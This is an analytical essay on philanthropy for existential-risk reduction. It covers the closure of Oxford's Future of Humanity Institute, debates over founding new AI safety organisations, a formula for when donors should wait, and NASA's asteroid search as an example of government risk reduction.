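Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* (2024), a report in the student newspaper Cherwell whose headline quotes one of FHI's critics, a university spokesperson called the closure a difficult decision and thanked the researchers for an important contribution, but gave no reason. The university later told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had closed FHI after doing so. Bostrom says Oxford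 told him privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute, and Ough reports that Oxford has not contradicted this.

Every former member of staff whom Ough interviewed believed that the faculty had meant to stifle FHI. Some also thought FHI had caused some of its own problems. Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former manager, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used the wrong email system and travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once ended up paying the monthly bill for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. Sandberg conceded that FHI had not invested enough in university politics and had made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of Oxford.

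These accounts overlap, since Sandberg himself attributes the unspent grant partly to the faculty's limited capacity for handling appointments, which is much the same reason Bostrom was given. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The disagreement is about whether the faculty couldn't run such an institute or didn't want to. If the faculty only lacked administrators, it is not obvious why it couldn't have hired more with some of the £13.3 million. The faculty's side is mostly missing because the man who chaired it from 2018 chose not to comment.

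Another possible cause is a scandal. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university denied that the email had anything to do with the closure. The scandal can't explain the freeze, which had started more than two years earlier, but it may have left FHI with less support when the faculty decided about the contracts.

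FHI's leaders discussed several possible solutions, including appointing a chief executive, joining one of the colleges, moving to the physics faculty, and leaving Oxford altogether. They were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

### Did Cambridge and Oxford's other institute do better?

In November 2024, Ough pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute, a comparable body in the same faculty as FHI, had survived. He described it as less zany and easier for academics to understand, but the institute closed eight months later.

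The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 to study unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good. By its own account, it published widely in peer-reviewed journals, ran 20 academic workshops and sent its economics trainees on to universities such as Stanford and MIT. It also recruited easily from other universities. Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to run it. Open Philanthropy recommended £2,395,000 for its operating costs, after an earlier grant in February 2023. The institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its own history gives no reason, so we can't assume it closed for the same reasons as FHI, but its closure does show that academic respectability and a large funder are not enough to keep an institute open.

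The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had a much slower start. Two years after its launch in 2012, its three founders had other full-time jobs, it had narrowly missed out on a large European grant, and its research programmes had not begun. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was moving there from FHI, wanted £1.5–2 million to fund a director, four researchers and a half-time administrator for three years. He thought paying for one researcher would be a poor test of the idea.

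CSER is the only one of the three still open. Bobokova's *CSER Opportunity* (2026) advertises a full-time research post there, funded from August 2026 to July 2029. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), lists an assistant professor in global risk among CSER's members. A university that creates such posts has probably begun to treat the subject as a normal part of its work.

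We can only guess why the Cambridge centre did better. One possible reason is that it got its early administrative help from a body that covers all the arts, humanities and social sciences, whereas FHI depended on a single subject's faculty. One surviving institute out of three is weak evidence, particularly as both closures happened in the same faculty. But a donor judging all three in 2018 by money, staff and fame would almost certainly have ranked FHI first.

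### How institutes drift from their mission

A long-lived institute may gradually turn to work that keeps it going but does little for its original purpose. In 2005 FHI aimed to become humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects, and later versions of its goals on its website were mostly rewordings, but its daily work drifted. From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million to study whether insurers who all rely on the same models of catastrophe might fail together. The research produced a useful scoring system, but Sandberg considered the research an unnatural fit for FHI, which later passed it on to others.

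FHI also chose to wind down most of its research on the ethics of human enhancement around 2010 because other subjects looked more important, even though academics and the public were still interested. Willingness to drop a subject in this way is a good sign in an institute, since continuing would have been easier and would have produced more papers.

A host university can also cause mission drift. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI mostly refused to change what it valued, and relations with the faculty suffered. The Global Priorities Institute fitted in better. Its publications cover population decline, animal welfare and ethical consumption as well as existential risk. Its mission was always that broad, so this isn't drift,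 but a donor interested only in existential risk would have been funding the other work too.

Unrestricted grants remedy drift caused by funders, as FHI found after 2017, but they don't reduce pressure from the host. Sandberg took some comfort that FHI had not outlived its purpose, and he worried about organisations that become "self-perpetuating users of resources". He is right about the danger, but closing an institute that still has ample funds is not an ideal way to avoid it.

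### Do layers of management make an institute worse?

People who want to do unusual research often distrust large organisations. Every layer of management adds someone who can refuse a proposal, and managers tend to prefer work they can easily defend to their superiors.

Suppose each manager approves 80 per cent of good proposals and 50 per cent of bad ones, and that they judge independently. With one manager, those are the shares that go ahead. With four in a row, 41 per cent of the good proposals survive and 6 per cent of the bad ones. If a bad proposal only wastes money, and the institute exists to find rare good ideas, three of those managers are doing more harm than good. If a bad proposal might lead someone to publish a recipe for a dangerous virus, they are well worth having. (Real managers know what their superiors dislike, so extra layers probably change less than this.)

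FHI itself had too little management. It gave structure very little weight, and Sandberg thinks it partly failed to replace its informal habits as it grew. Ó hÉigeartaigh said in 2014 that FHI was short of managers and support staff, and that more of them would increase everyone's output, including Bostrom's. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 and wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The managers who held FHI back were above it, in a faculty that mainly taught and researched philosophy. A donor should therefore pay more attention to what an institute's managers are trying to achieve than to how many there are.

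Expanding a good institute also has advantages over founding a new one. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, whose author had just started one, argues for founding more but concedes that it is normally much smarter to join an existing organisation, find a mentor and build it up from within. An institute already has accountants and a payroll, can move people to an urgent project in weeks, and can end a failed project without closing down. However, founders often work harder for an organisation that feels like theirs.

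FHI's 2014 costs allow a rough estimate of how much expanding an established institute saves. Five more researchers at £77,000 each would have cost FHI £385,000 a year. A new organisation would have avoided the university's £8,000 charge for each researcher. But if it had needed another £150,000 a year for a director and the administration that FHI already had, it would have cost £495,000, or £99,000 per researcher. On that assumption, expanding FHI would have been about a fifth cheaper.

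The saving assumes the institute can spend the grant. It shrinks if part of the grant goes unspent, and disappears if the institute can spend less than 78 per cent (77/99). FHI probably spent well under 78 per cent of its £13.3 million.

### Conditions that favour an established institute

An established institute is the strongest candidate when the task needs authority or continuity. For example, a health ministry that wants advice on engineered pandemics for the next ten years will want an adviser that is likto exist for that long. A six-month software project needs neither authority nor continuity, and Kulveit's experience suggests that a university may be the wrong place for it.

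The institute must also have room for more funding. FHI had it in late 2012, when it advertised a post, found four applicants it wanted, and could pay for only one. It hired another a year later, and a third joined a different project within months, one that Ó hÉigeartaigh considered valuable. He estimated that extra money would have paid for a few more years of research. He expected talent to become more of a constraint if FHI received £2 million at short notice, but thought a more systematic search would solve the problem.

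Finally, the institute's host has to let it hire. Donors can easily miss this because a list of publications doesn't show it. They can ask how much of its last large grant the institute has spent, how long it takes from a grant's approval to a new researcher's first day, who can veto an appointment, and whether the money can follow a team that leaves. If the answers are worrying, the donor can pay in yearly instalments or through a separate charity. Open Philanthropy paid its grants to the Global Priorities Institute through both Oxford and the Effective Ventures Foundation.

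An established research institute is a better choice if it can soon hire someone with a new donation. The Future of Humanity Institute met this test in 2013, when it had good applicants waiting and its faculty was still appointing them. In 2021 it was more famous and had far more money, but the faculty had stopped making appointments, so a donor who wanted to fund new hires should have given elsewhere.

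## When is it better to found a new organisation, or to wait for one?

If the existing organisations can't hire, or don't deserve the money, a donor can help someone found a new one or save the money until a better one exists. People have argued for both options, mostly in AI safety, and both arguments rely on guesses about organisations that don't exist yet.

### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

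In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn argued for founding new AI safety organisations. He had recently started one himself, Apollo Research, and admitted that this biased him. He thought it was normally better to join an existing organisation, but considered AI safety an exception because its organisations were growing too slowly to employ everyone who could contribute.

His main evidence was the number of good people he saw organisations reject. Apollo was still hiring when he wrote, and he thought its applicants could probably staff a handful of new organisations. He had also seen AI companies and training programmes turn down people he considered good enough. He guessed, without a solid method, that there were between 2 and 20 times as many able people as places. The lower figure covered people who could do useful work within a month of starting, and the higher one added those who would need up to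 six months and a decent mentor.

Some of these people could work alone on small grants, but Hobbhahn thought few would take the risk, particularly if they had families or established careers. One reader, a machine learning engineer who had led a team in his previous job, had taken it. He had spent about a year and a half working alone on AI safety while many organisations rejected him, and he was sick of having no colleagues. His comment helped him find a good position, so part of the problem may have been that able people and employers couldn't find each other, and founding another organisation is an expensive way to fix that.

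Counting rejections also exaggerates the shortage of places. If ten organisations have five places each, and the same 100 able people apply to all ten, each organisation gets 20 good applicants per place, but the field as a whole has only two per place. Another reader wondered why some of these jobs paid so much if so many people could do them.

Hobbhahn thought little would be lost by trying, even if more than half of the new organisations failed. Most of their staff would otherwise have done nothing for AI safety, and some might have joined teams that make AI more capable. After a failure, they could take their new skills elsewhere. This argument addresses the loss of people's time better than the loss of money. He suggested a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for groups of up to five, so a year's trial could cost $1.5 million, and he wasn't sure the funding existed. A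 programme officer at Open Philanthropy wrote that it hoped to fund some new organisations, but that founders wouldn't necessarily find it easy to raise money there.

Finally, Hobbhahn doubted that existing organisations could grow the field fast enough. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people and the Apollo programme 400,000, while he put the number working full-time on AI alignment at 100 to 500. If alignment is about as hard as those projects, the field has to grow roughly a thousandfold. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, the field would have to grow tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn preferred to plan for 2033 or earlier, so he wanted tenfold growth every two years. The comparison probably overstates how many researchers the field needs, because most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories.

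### What had changed by 2026?

The field grew much more slowly than that. Tenfold growth would have produced between 1,000 and 5,000 people by 2025, but there were about 600 technical AI safety staff that year. The number of technical organisations had been growing by 24 per cent a year, and at that rate it takes almost eleven years to grow tenfold.

Funding has become much easier to find. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A grant to a new group is therefore less likely to take money from a better one, which strengthens the weakest part of Hobbhahn's argument.

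It is harder to say whether there is still a surplus of talent. In the discussion of his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS reported that its training programme accepted 33 per cent of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3 per cent in the summer of 2025. The lower rate could mean that a growing number of able people are missing out, or just that more people apply. Coefficient Giving believes there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which seems to be the opposite of Hobbhahn's complaint.

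Graduates who see a surplus of talent and funders who see a shortage can both be right if the people missing are those who could lead. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (August 2026), EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, argued that the field had many courses and fellowships for developing people but far fewer ways to get organisations started, and that good founders were hard to find.

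### The objections and Hobbhahn's replies

Some people thought the field lacked good research agendas rather than organisations to pursue them. Hobbhahn replied that people can learn to lead research, and that he knew many with no experience of leading it who could run an agenda for three to ten people. A new group could spend its first year replicating other people's work, extending an existing agenda, or taking on projects that established organisations had no time for. This is a good answer where a replication would settle a question. It is less convincing for theoretical work, since a group that spends a year extending a mistaken theory learns little about choosing a better one.

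A related objection was that new staff need mentors, who were already scarce. Hobbhahn thought that many fairly junior people would make good mentors, and that some of the best existing mentors had jobs at large AI companies that involved little mentoring. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 still considered the lack of senior supervisors a major constraint. Yet Kidd reported that MATS accepted every would-be mentor in the summer of 2022 and only 27 per cent for the winter of 2026. Many people seem willing to supervise, and the disagreement is about how many would do it well.

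A new organisation can also make the shortage worse if its founder was a mentor somewhere else. The staff might otherwise be idle, but the founder would usually be doing useful work elsewhere. Suppose a senior researcher's work is worth three units a year in her present job. If she founds an organisation, she and five junior colleagues will produce six units a year in total if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Leaving is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. A junior researcher whose work is worth one unit a year would need a chance of only about 17 per cent, though he is also less likely to succeed.

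Others worried that new organisations would do harm. OpenAI had received a large starting grant from Open Philanthropy and then became one of the biggest developers of advanced AI. Hobbhahn accepted that this called for caution. But he thought an organisation with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train models close to the frontier, and that funders could choose leaders with a record of caring about safety for the right reasons. The $50 million threshold is less reassuring now that a single grant can be several times that size, although frontier models have also become more expensive to train.

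It also covers only one kind of harm. One reader pointed out that every additional independent organisation can leak dangerous information, or act on its own when everyone else thinks it should not. He wanted new teams to work under existing organisations, with limited access to such information. That seems right for a laboratory that handles pathogens, but the danger is smaller for a group that writes about AI policy, and the loss of independence might matter more.

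The last objection was that a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work, and that those people already find jobs. Hobbhahn replied that it is hard to predict who they will be, and that they achieve more with a team around them. How much the objection matters depends on how well organisations choose their staff. For example, there might be 1,000 applicants for 200 places at existing organisations, with 100 applicants who would each produce ten units of good work and 900 who would each produce one. If the organisations choose perfectly, their 200 recruits produce 1,100 units, and another 200 places add only 200 units. If they choose at random, the first 200 recruits produce about 380 units, and the next 200 produce just as much. Real hiring is somewhere between the two, so new places are worth having, but the average new recruit would probably produce less than the average existing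 one.

### Do founders need strategic judgement?

Kidd argued that AI safety gives founders too little status compared with researchers. He disclosed his own interest as a founder, and said that many of his claims had less support than he would have liked. Applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50 per cent a year, and applications from trainees were growing faster, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 25 per cent. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, which requires growth of 33 to 78 per cent a year. At 25 per cent, it would become six times larger.

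He said founders were scarce partly because the sceptical, cautious people who worry most about AI are often not the sort who start companies, and partly because research jobs brought more prestige and often better pay. He said grantmakers had also held back young organisations, sometimes deliberately, because they thought rapid growth was risky. He recommended more incubators (programmes that help founders start an organisation), more publicity for successful founders, and grants specifically for new organisations.

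A commenter with long experience of selecting grant applicants agreed that more people should found organisations but thought Kidd had argued for it badly. He suggested that the obvious examples of AI safety founders were the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. He thought the best organisations came from people who had written a great deal and developed their own understanding of the problem. Encouraging young people to found organisations without that background, he argued, would usually produce companies that make vaguely safety-related training tasks and sell them to the large AI developers.

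He mainly argued that charities can't rely on the market to correct them. An ordinary start-up with a bad idea runs out of customers, but a charity with a bad theory of change can continue for as long as its funders share the mistake. Founders therefore need good enough judgement to notice when their work isn't helping. Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas on other people, but didn't think they all had to publish research. He knew of only two companies of the kind the commenter feared, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. The commenter replied that such companies had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that there would be many more within a year or two.

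They also disagreed about whether rapid growth had already lowered standards at MATS. The commenter thought the typical participant had been getting worse, and that half of the participants could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd denied this and said that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had improved. Both could be right, because better programmers do not necessarily understand the risk better. If so, MATS may have become better at supplying employers while its graduates became less able to found new organisations.

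The commenter seems right about founders who intend to decide for themselves what the field needs. His objection is much weaker when the task is narrow and someone else has already worked out why it matters. A good manager who knows little about AI strategy could run a service that tests laboratory security to an agreed standard. But the founder then relies on the funder's judgement, and if the funder is wrong, every organisation it commissioned will be wrong in the same way. Another reader asked how anyone could identify good strategic judgement, which is a fair question about both the founder and the funder.

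### What funders now offer

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind on 9 September 2026 to find people who will found AI safety organisations. The project recruits scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals, according to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*. It lists organisations it would like to see founded but accepts other ideas. It will fund individuals who haven't yet set up a legal entity, and is open to some for-profit companies.

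Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes smaller offers that were also open in November 2026. BlueDot Impact, which began by running AI safety courses, gives seed grants to new projects and organisations, and Halcyon Futures makes grants and investments to launch them.

| Funder and stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, seed | $20,000 to $200,000 | 6–12 months to get started |
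| Tailwind, pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months to test an idea and build a team |
| Halcyon, nonprofit seed | Up to $3 million | Starting a new nonprofit |
| Tailwind, seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months to launch and grow |
| Tailwind, scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Outstanding founding teams, or organisations with a strong record |

Tailwind's figures are the sizes of the grants it offers, and they don't show how much it has paid out. The pre-seed stage is close to the starter package Hobbhahn proposed three years earlier.

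Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sensibly advises people not to found an organisation unless they are ready to give it considerable time for years. An existing organisation may be better if the work needs its expertise, relationships or reputation, or becomes cheaper at a larger scale. The FAQ also says applicants should talk to anyone already doing similar work, and that they may propose a new team inside an existing organisation. If Coefficient Giving funded only new organisations, people would have a reason to found one when they should join an existing one.

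Some new organisations have already received more funding than established ones. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The grant was Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety, and more than twice what it recommended around the same time for either Redwood Research or Epoch AI. Unlike those two, Resolution has no track record, so the grant is mostly a judgement about Irving and his colleagues.

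Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to build an institute that will draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. The institute hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to the newsletter *Open Thread 451*. A founder who must give up a safe job will appreciate a quick decision, but a grantmaker can't learn much in 12 days about how an organisation that doesn't exist will behave. Very few people are available to vet such proposals, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

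### What have incubators achieved?

Halcyon reports 30 new organisations and companies, $500 million in later funding, and 200 people it helped to change careers. BlueDot's Incubator Week is a five-day programme that offers up to $200,000 to people whose pitch it backs. Its 50 participants have raised more than $10 million from outside funders. Manifund took these figures from the incubators themselves.

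Fundraising totals show that investors and donors wanted to fund the founders. Halcyon's organisations raised an average of about $17 million, but one or two successful companies could account for most of the total. An incubator that chooses founders who were already likely to raise money will also have high totals, even if it did little to help them.

Later funding is also less independent than it looks. BlueDot introduces its grantees to Coefficient Giving, which is a major funder of BlueDot. If Coefficient then funds one of these grantees, it may be relying partly on BlueDot's opinion, yet BlueDot can count the grant as evidence that its opinion was good.

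Catalyze Impact, another incubator, has presented its founders' plans to funders. One group, which planned to build tools to speed up safety research, wanted $400,000 for three technical co-founders and start-up costs. A donor considering such a proposal would want to know how many earlier groups still existed after three years, what they had produced, and how they compared with groups the incubator had narrowly rejected. Donors can't learn any of this from the total money raised, so they should give an incubator's selection only modest weight.

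### Saving the money for a better organisation

In 2010 a critic of the Singularity Institute proposed that its donors wait. He thought existential risk ultimately mattered more than aid to poor countries, but he didn't think the institute was open or accountable enough to deserve support. He recommended putting the money into a donor-advised fund, where donors give up the money for good, let it grow, and later recommend which charities should receive it. They could support a more accountable organisation once one existed. Karnofsky discussed the same kind of fund in 2012 and thought Vanguard, Schwab and Fidelity were all unlikely to refuse a donation to an organisation like the institute. Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed.

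The 2010 proposal had a gap because the critic had not yet investigated the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute looked highly credible to him, but he doubted that it could use more money. A reader had heard that it could employ another researcher, and by late 2012 it certainly could, since it had more good applicants than it could pay for. A donor who finds one charity disappointing should check the others before deciding to wait.

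Waiting also makes sense only if a better organisation is likely to appear. In 2012, the commenter Wei Dai asked Karnofsky how likely a good enough organisation was to appear within five or ten years.

The critic of 2010 got at least part of what he wanted, from the same institute under new management. In February 2014 he added a note that it had changed substantially and that his criticisms no longer applied. Its leaders had needed donations in the meantime, so if every donor had followed his advice, it might not have survived to improve. When a whole field waits, it affects which organisations are available later, though a single donor usually doesn't.

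### A formula for waiting

Let a gift to the best existing organisation be worth 1 today. A better organisation, *m* times as good, appears during the wait with probability *q*. If it doesn't, the donor gives to the existing one after all. Either way, the delay destroys a share *d* of the value, because some of the work comes too late. Waiting is better when

(1 − *d*)(*q*·*m* + 1 − *q*) > 1.

With *q* = 0.2 and *m* = 3, the second bracket is 1.4, and waiting is better if *d* is below 1 − 1/1.4, or about 0.29. The table shows the largest loss from delay a donor should accept for other values of *q* and *m*.

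| Chance that a better organisation appears | Twice as good | Three times as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9% | 31% |
| 20% | 17% | 29% | 64% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 82% |

A donor who expects only slightly better organisations should hardly ever wait. The right-hand column shows why waiting is so attractive to people who consider the existing options nearly worthless. But *q* is the chance both that a better organisation appears and that they recognise it. Someone who couldn't tell in 2012 whether the Singularity Institute was any good might have had the same trouble with its successor.

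There is some evidence that better options do appear. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* about advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly funds work against AI risk. He struggled to find applications that deserved money in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025. A donor who saved in 2021 would have had far more to choose from three years later. But having more good options doesn't mean the best organisation in 2024 was much better than the best in 2021, and some of the new ones could apply only because earlier donors had funded them instead of waiting.

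The formula also assumes that the donor waits for the whole period, which is unnecessary. Suppose an organisation three times as good has a 4.4 per cent chance of appearing each year, or about 20 per cent over five years. A donor who must wait all five years can accept a loss of about 6.5 per cent a year, while one who looks again every year and gives as soon as the organisation appears can accept about 8 per cent. A donor who decides to wait should therefore set a date for reconsidering.

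### Deadlines, returns and other donors' money

Short deadlines increase *d*. Suppose each year brings a 10 per cent chance that the outcome is settled before the donation can matter, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the important decisions have been made. After five years only 59 per cent of the value is left, so *d* is 0.41 and giving now is better in the main example. At 3 per cent a year, *d* is 0.14 and waiting is better. A donor who worries about asteroids can therefore wait, whereas one who shares Hobbhahn's view of AI should give now unless they think the existing organisations are very weak.

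Organisations also take time to hire and plan, so a gift that arrives just before the deadline is worth little. Coefficient Giving cites this as a reason that money now is worth more than money in two years. As a funder that wants its grantees to expand, it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for any work that can't start at full scale.

Investment returns strengthen the case for waiting. If the money grows by a factor *G* after inflation, and more money buys proportionally more good, the condition for waiting becomes *G*(1 − *d*)(*q*·*m* + 1 − *q*) > 1. At 5 per cent a year for five years, *G* is 1.28, and the largest acceptable *d* in the main example rises from 0.29 to 0.44.

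But a dollar may buy less later if other donors are about to give much more to the same charities. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, made this argument about Anthropic's employees, as reported in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The company's shares have since begun trading, and its seven founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their equity was worth $112 billion at the initial public offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

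Nobody knows how much of this will go to existential risk. By comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* guesses that all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion, and that the field might eventually receive that much every year. If the new money halves what a dollar achieves over five years, the donor's 28 per cent return doesn't make up for it. The left-hand side of the condition is then 1.28 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.89, so waiting is the worse choice even if the delay itself does no damage.

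The existing organisations may be unable to use all this money well, which weakens Kaufman's argument for giving it to them. In *The Flood*, Leicht described this problem in American AI policy, where only a handful of advocacy groups could absorb large political donations. Donors could give these groups more than they can use and provoke a backlash, or hold off altogether. He preferred to build a wider range of organisations before most of the money arrives. His reasoning suggests that early donations are most valuable when they build organisations that can use later ones.

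The returns are a further problem if the savings are invested in AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspected that the main AI safety funders were heavily exposed to such a crash. One person he consulted had got an estimate of 10 per cent from an AI model, but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because money would be worth much less to AI safety after one anyway.

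That may be too optimistic for a waiting donor whose savings are in AI companies, because the savings grow most when delay does the most harm. Suppose a boom and a crash are equally likely. In a boom the savings triple, but AI arrives so quickly that the delay destroys 80 per cent of the value of giving. In a crash the savings fall to 40 per cent of what they were, and the delay destroys only 10 per cent. On average, waiting keeps (3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9)/2 = 0.48 of the value of giving now. Multiplying by 1.4 for the chance of a better organisation raises this to about 0.67. Averaging the growth in savings (1.7) and the share of value left (0.55) separately before multiplying would give about 1.3, and wrongly favour waiting. A donor who means to wait should at least move the savings out of AI companies.

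### Paying for the better organisation

A donor who would otherwise wait can also spend some of the money to make a better organisation more likely. Someone with $1 million might put $100,000 towards a founder's first year and save the rest. If this raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.4, with *m* still 3, the remaining 90 per cent is worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 before any loss from delay, compared with 1.4 for saving everything. The largest acceptable loss from delay, *d*, rises from 0.29 to 0.38. The grant has to raise *q* above about 0.28 to be worth its cost, so the donor needs to have in mind a particular founder who probably couldn't get started without it.

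In 2010 few donors could have found such a person. Now several funders are looking for founders, and a private donor who backs one of their favourites may only replace money the founder would have received anyway. The donor is more likely to make a difference by backing founders whom the large funders can't or won't support, for example because the work concerns a risk outside their programmes. Tailwind automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a team that wants to prepare for a supervolcano would need another funder.

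## When do organisations with another purpose do more to reduce the risk?

Organisations with another purpose hold most of the money and authority that could reduce existential risks. In 2012 the American government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity, which covers pandemics, bioterrorism and dangerous biological research. Berger (2014) knew of only one American foundation working on biosecurity when writing *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, a review for Open Philanthropy.

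People make two claims about how organisations with another purpose reduce existential risk. The first is that they can reduce a risk directly, because they have the telescopes, laboratories or legal powers needed. The second is that ordinary good work, such as teaching children or treating the sick, reduces risk indirectly by making societies richer, wiser or more cooperative. These claims need different evidence, because a donor can't infer from a space agency's success in finding asteroids that better schools make nuclear war less likely.

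### NASA's search for large asteroids

The best example of direct risk reduction is the search for near-Earth asteroids. In 1998 NASA told Congress that it would find 90 per cent of those more than a kilometre across within ten years, and it met that target slightly late. By 2014, according to Berger, it had tracked 93 per cent of the asteroids large enough to cause a "possible global catastrophe", and all of those as large as the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. None was on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries.

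By Berger's figures, the estimated chance of a possible global catastrophe was about 1 in 700,000 a year, or 1 in 7,000 a century, before the search. Ruling out 93 per cent of the asteroids left 7 per cent of that risk, or about 1 in 100,000 a century.

The search for large asteroids lowered only the estimate of the risk, since it didn't change any asteroid's path. But in 1998 nobody knew that the large asteroids would miss, and if one had been on course to hit Earth, decades of warning might have let a space agency deflect it. The results also allowed everyone else to focus on other problems.

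In the table, Shulman's "few million dollars a year" is counted as $4 million a year for 20 years, or $80 million in total. The figures also depend on the assumption that a space agency could have deflected any asteroid found in time.

| Impacts counted | Chance per century before the search | Chance left in 2014 | Cost per 0.01 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible global catastrophe | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $60 million |
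| As large as the dinosaurs' asteroid | 1 in 1,000,000 | Almost none | $8 billion |

The search was a cheap way to protect against a global catastrophe. But if only the largest impacts threaten extinction, it cost more than the $3 billion per 0.01 points at which Sempere would refuse to fund a project. The right figure for existential risk is probably between the two rows, since civilisation might never recover from a smaller impact. Still, although the search is a favourite example of successful work on existential risk, most of its value may come from protecting against disasters that humanity would survive.

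Further spending would do much less good per dollar than the first $80 million, because finding every remaining large asteroid would remove a risk of only 1 in 100,000. Berger thought comets might pose a similar risk but understood that they were much harder to detect. In 2005 Congress gave NASA a different job, which was to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. By then it had found fewer than half. An impact by one of these could devastate a region but would be very unlikely to end civilisation. It makes sense for a government to worry about that, but a donor to existential-risk work can't assume that an agency will keep working on the part of the problem the donor cares about.

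Nobody outside government matched what NASA did. The B612 Foundation, whose privately funded space telescope looked promising in 2013, never launched it.

### What can an agency's authority not do?

Finding asteroids suited an agency unusually well. Astronomers already knew how to do it, Congress could check progress by counting the asteroids found, and a bad search wouldn't have made an impact more likely. Pandemics are harder in all three respects. Despite the $5 billion, many of the people Open Philanthropy spoke to thought America was poorly prepared for one.

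An agency's authority can delay the response to a threat, as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, sent out a test that many state laboratories couldn't get to work. Other laboratories had developed their own tests, but they couldn't use them without emergency authorisation from the drug regulator, which relaxed this rule only at the end of the month.

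More money for the agency would have done little to change that rule. A small outside group might have saved several weeks if, a few years earlier, it had persuaded the regulator to give up some of its authority and let qualified laboratories use their own tests in an emergency.

Using a government's authority to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can itself be dangerous. Shulman told GiveWell that countries would go as far as sanctions or war to stop others from acquiring them, so greater effort by a foreign ministry could make a war more likely.

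### Why general institutions neglect these risks

A common objection to relying on general institutions is that they are the reason the problems are neglected. Berger explains that governments and insurers might ignore a very unlikely catastrophe because much of the benefit of preventing it goes to future generations, who can't hold anyone to account today. The rest is spread so thinly across the people now alive that no group has much reason to campaign for prevention.

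The funding he found in 2014 fits this explanation. American philanthropists gave hundreds of millions of dollars a year to work on climate change and tens of millions to nuclear security. He knew of no other global catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions from philanthropy. His team found only about $10 million a year worldwide for research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and most of that came from governments.

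The asteroid search is a partial answer, since it had no powerful constituency either. But it cost a few million dollars a year and upset nobody. A government is much less likely to accept a costly restriction on a profitable industry for the sake of people who won't be born for centuries.

### Reasons for people who don't care about the far future

In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015), who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, accepts that the far future matters but points out that many people aren't moved by it. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved in 20 years' time at 25 per cent a year and lives saved in 100 years' time at 8 per cent, so they valued one life saved today as much as about 87 in 20 years or 2,200 in a century. People with these preferences won't pay much to protect those who might live a million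 years from now.

Baum thinks they might still support most of the same work, for two reasons. Apart from a few remote events, such as the gradual warming of the Sun, the catastrophes he lists could happen soon, so preventing them protects people who are already alive. Many protective measures also have co-benefits, his term for benefits unrelated to the catastrophe. For instance, measures against a global pandemic can also protect people from ordinary diseases.

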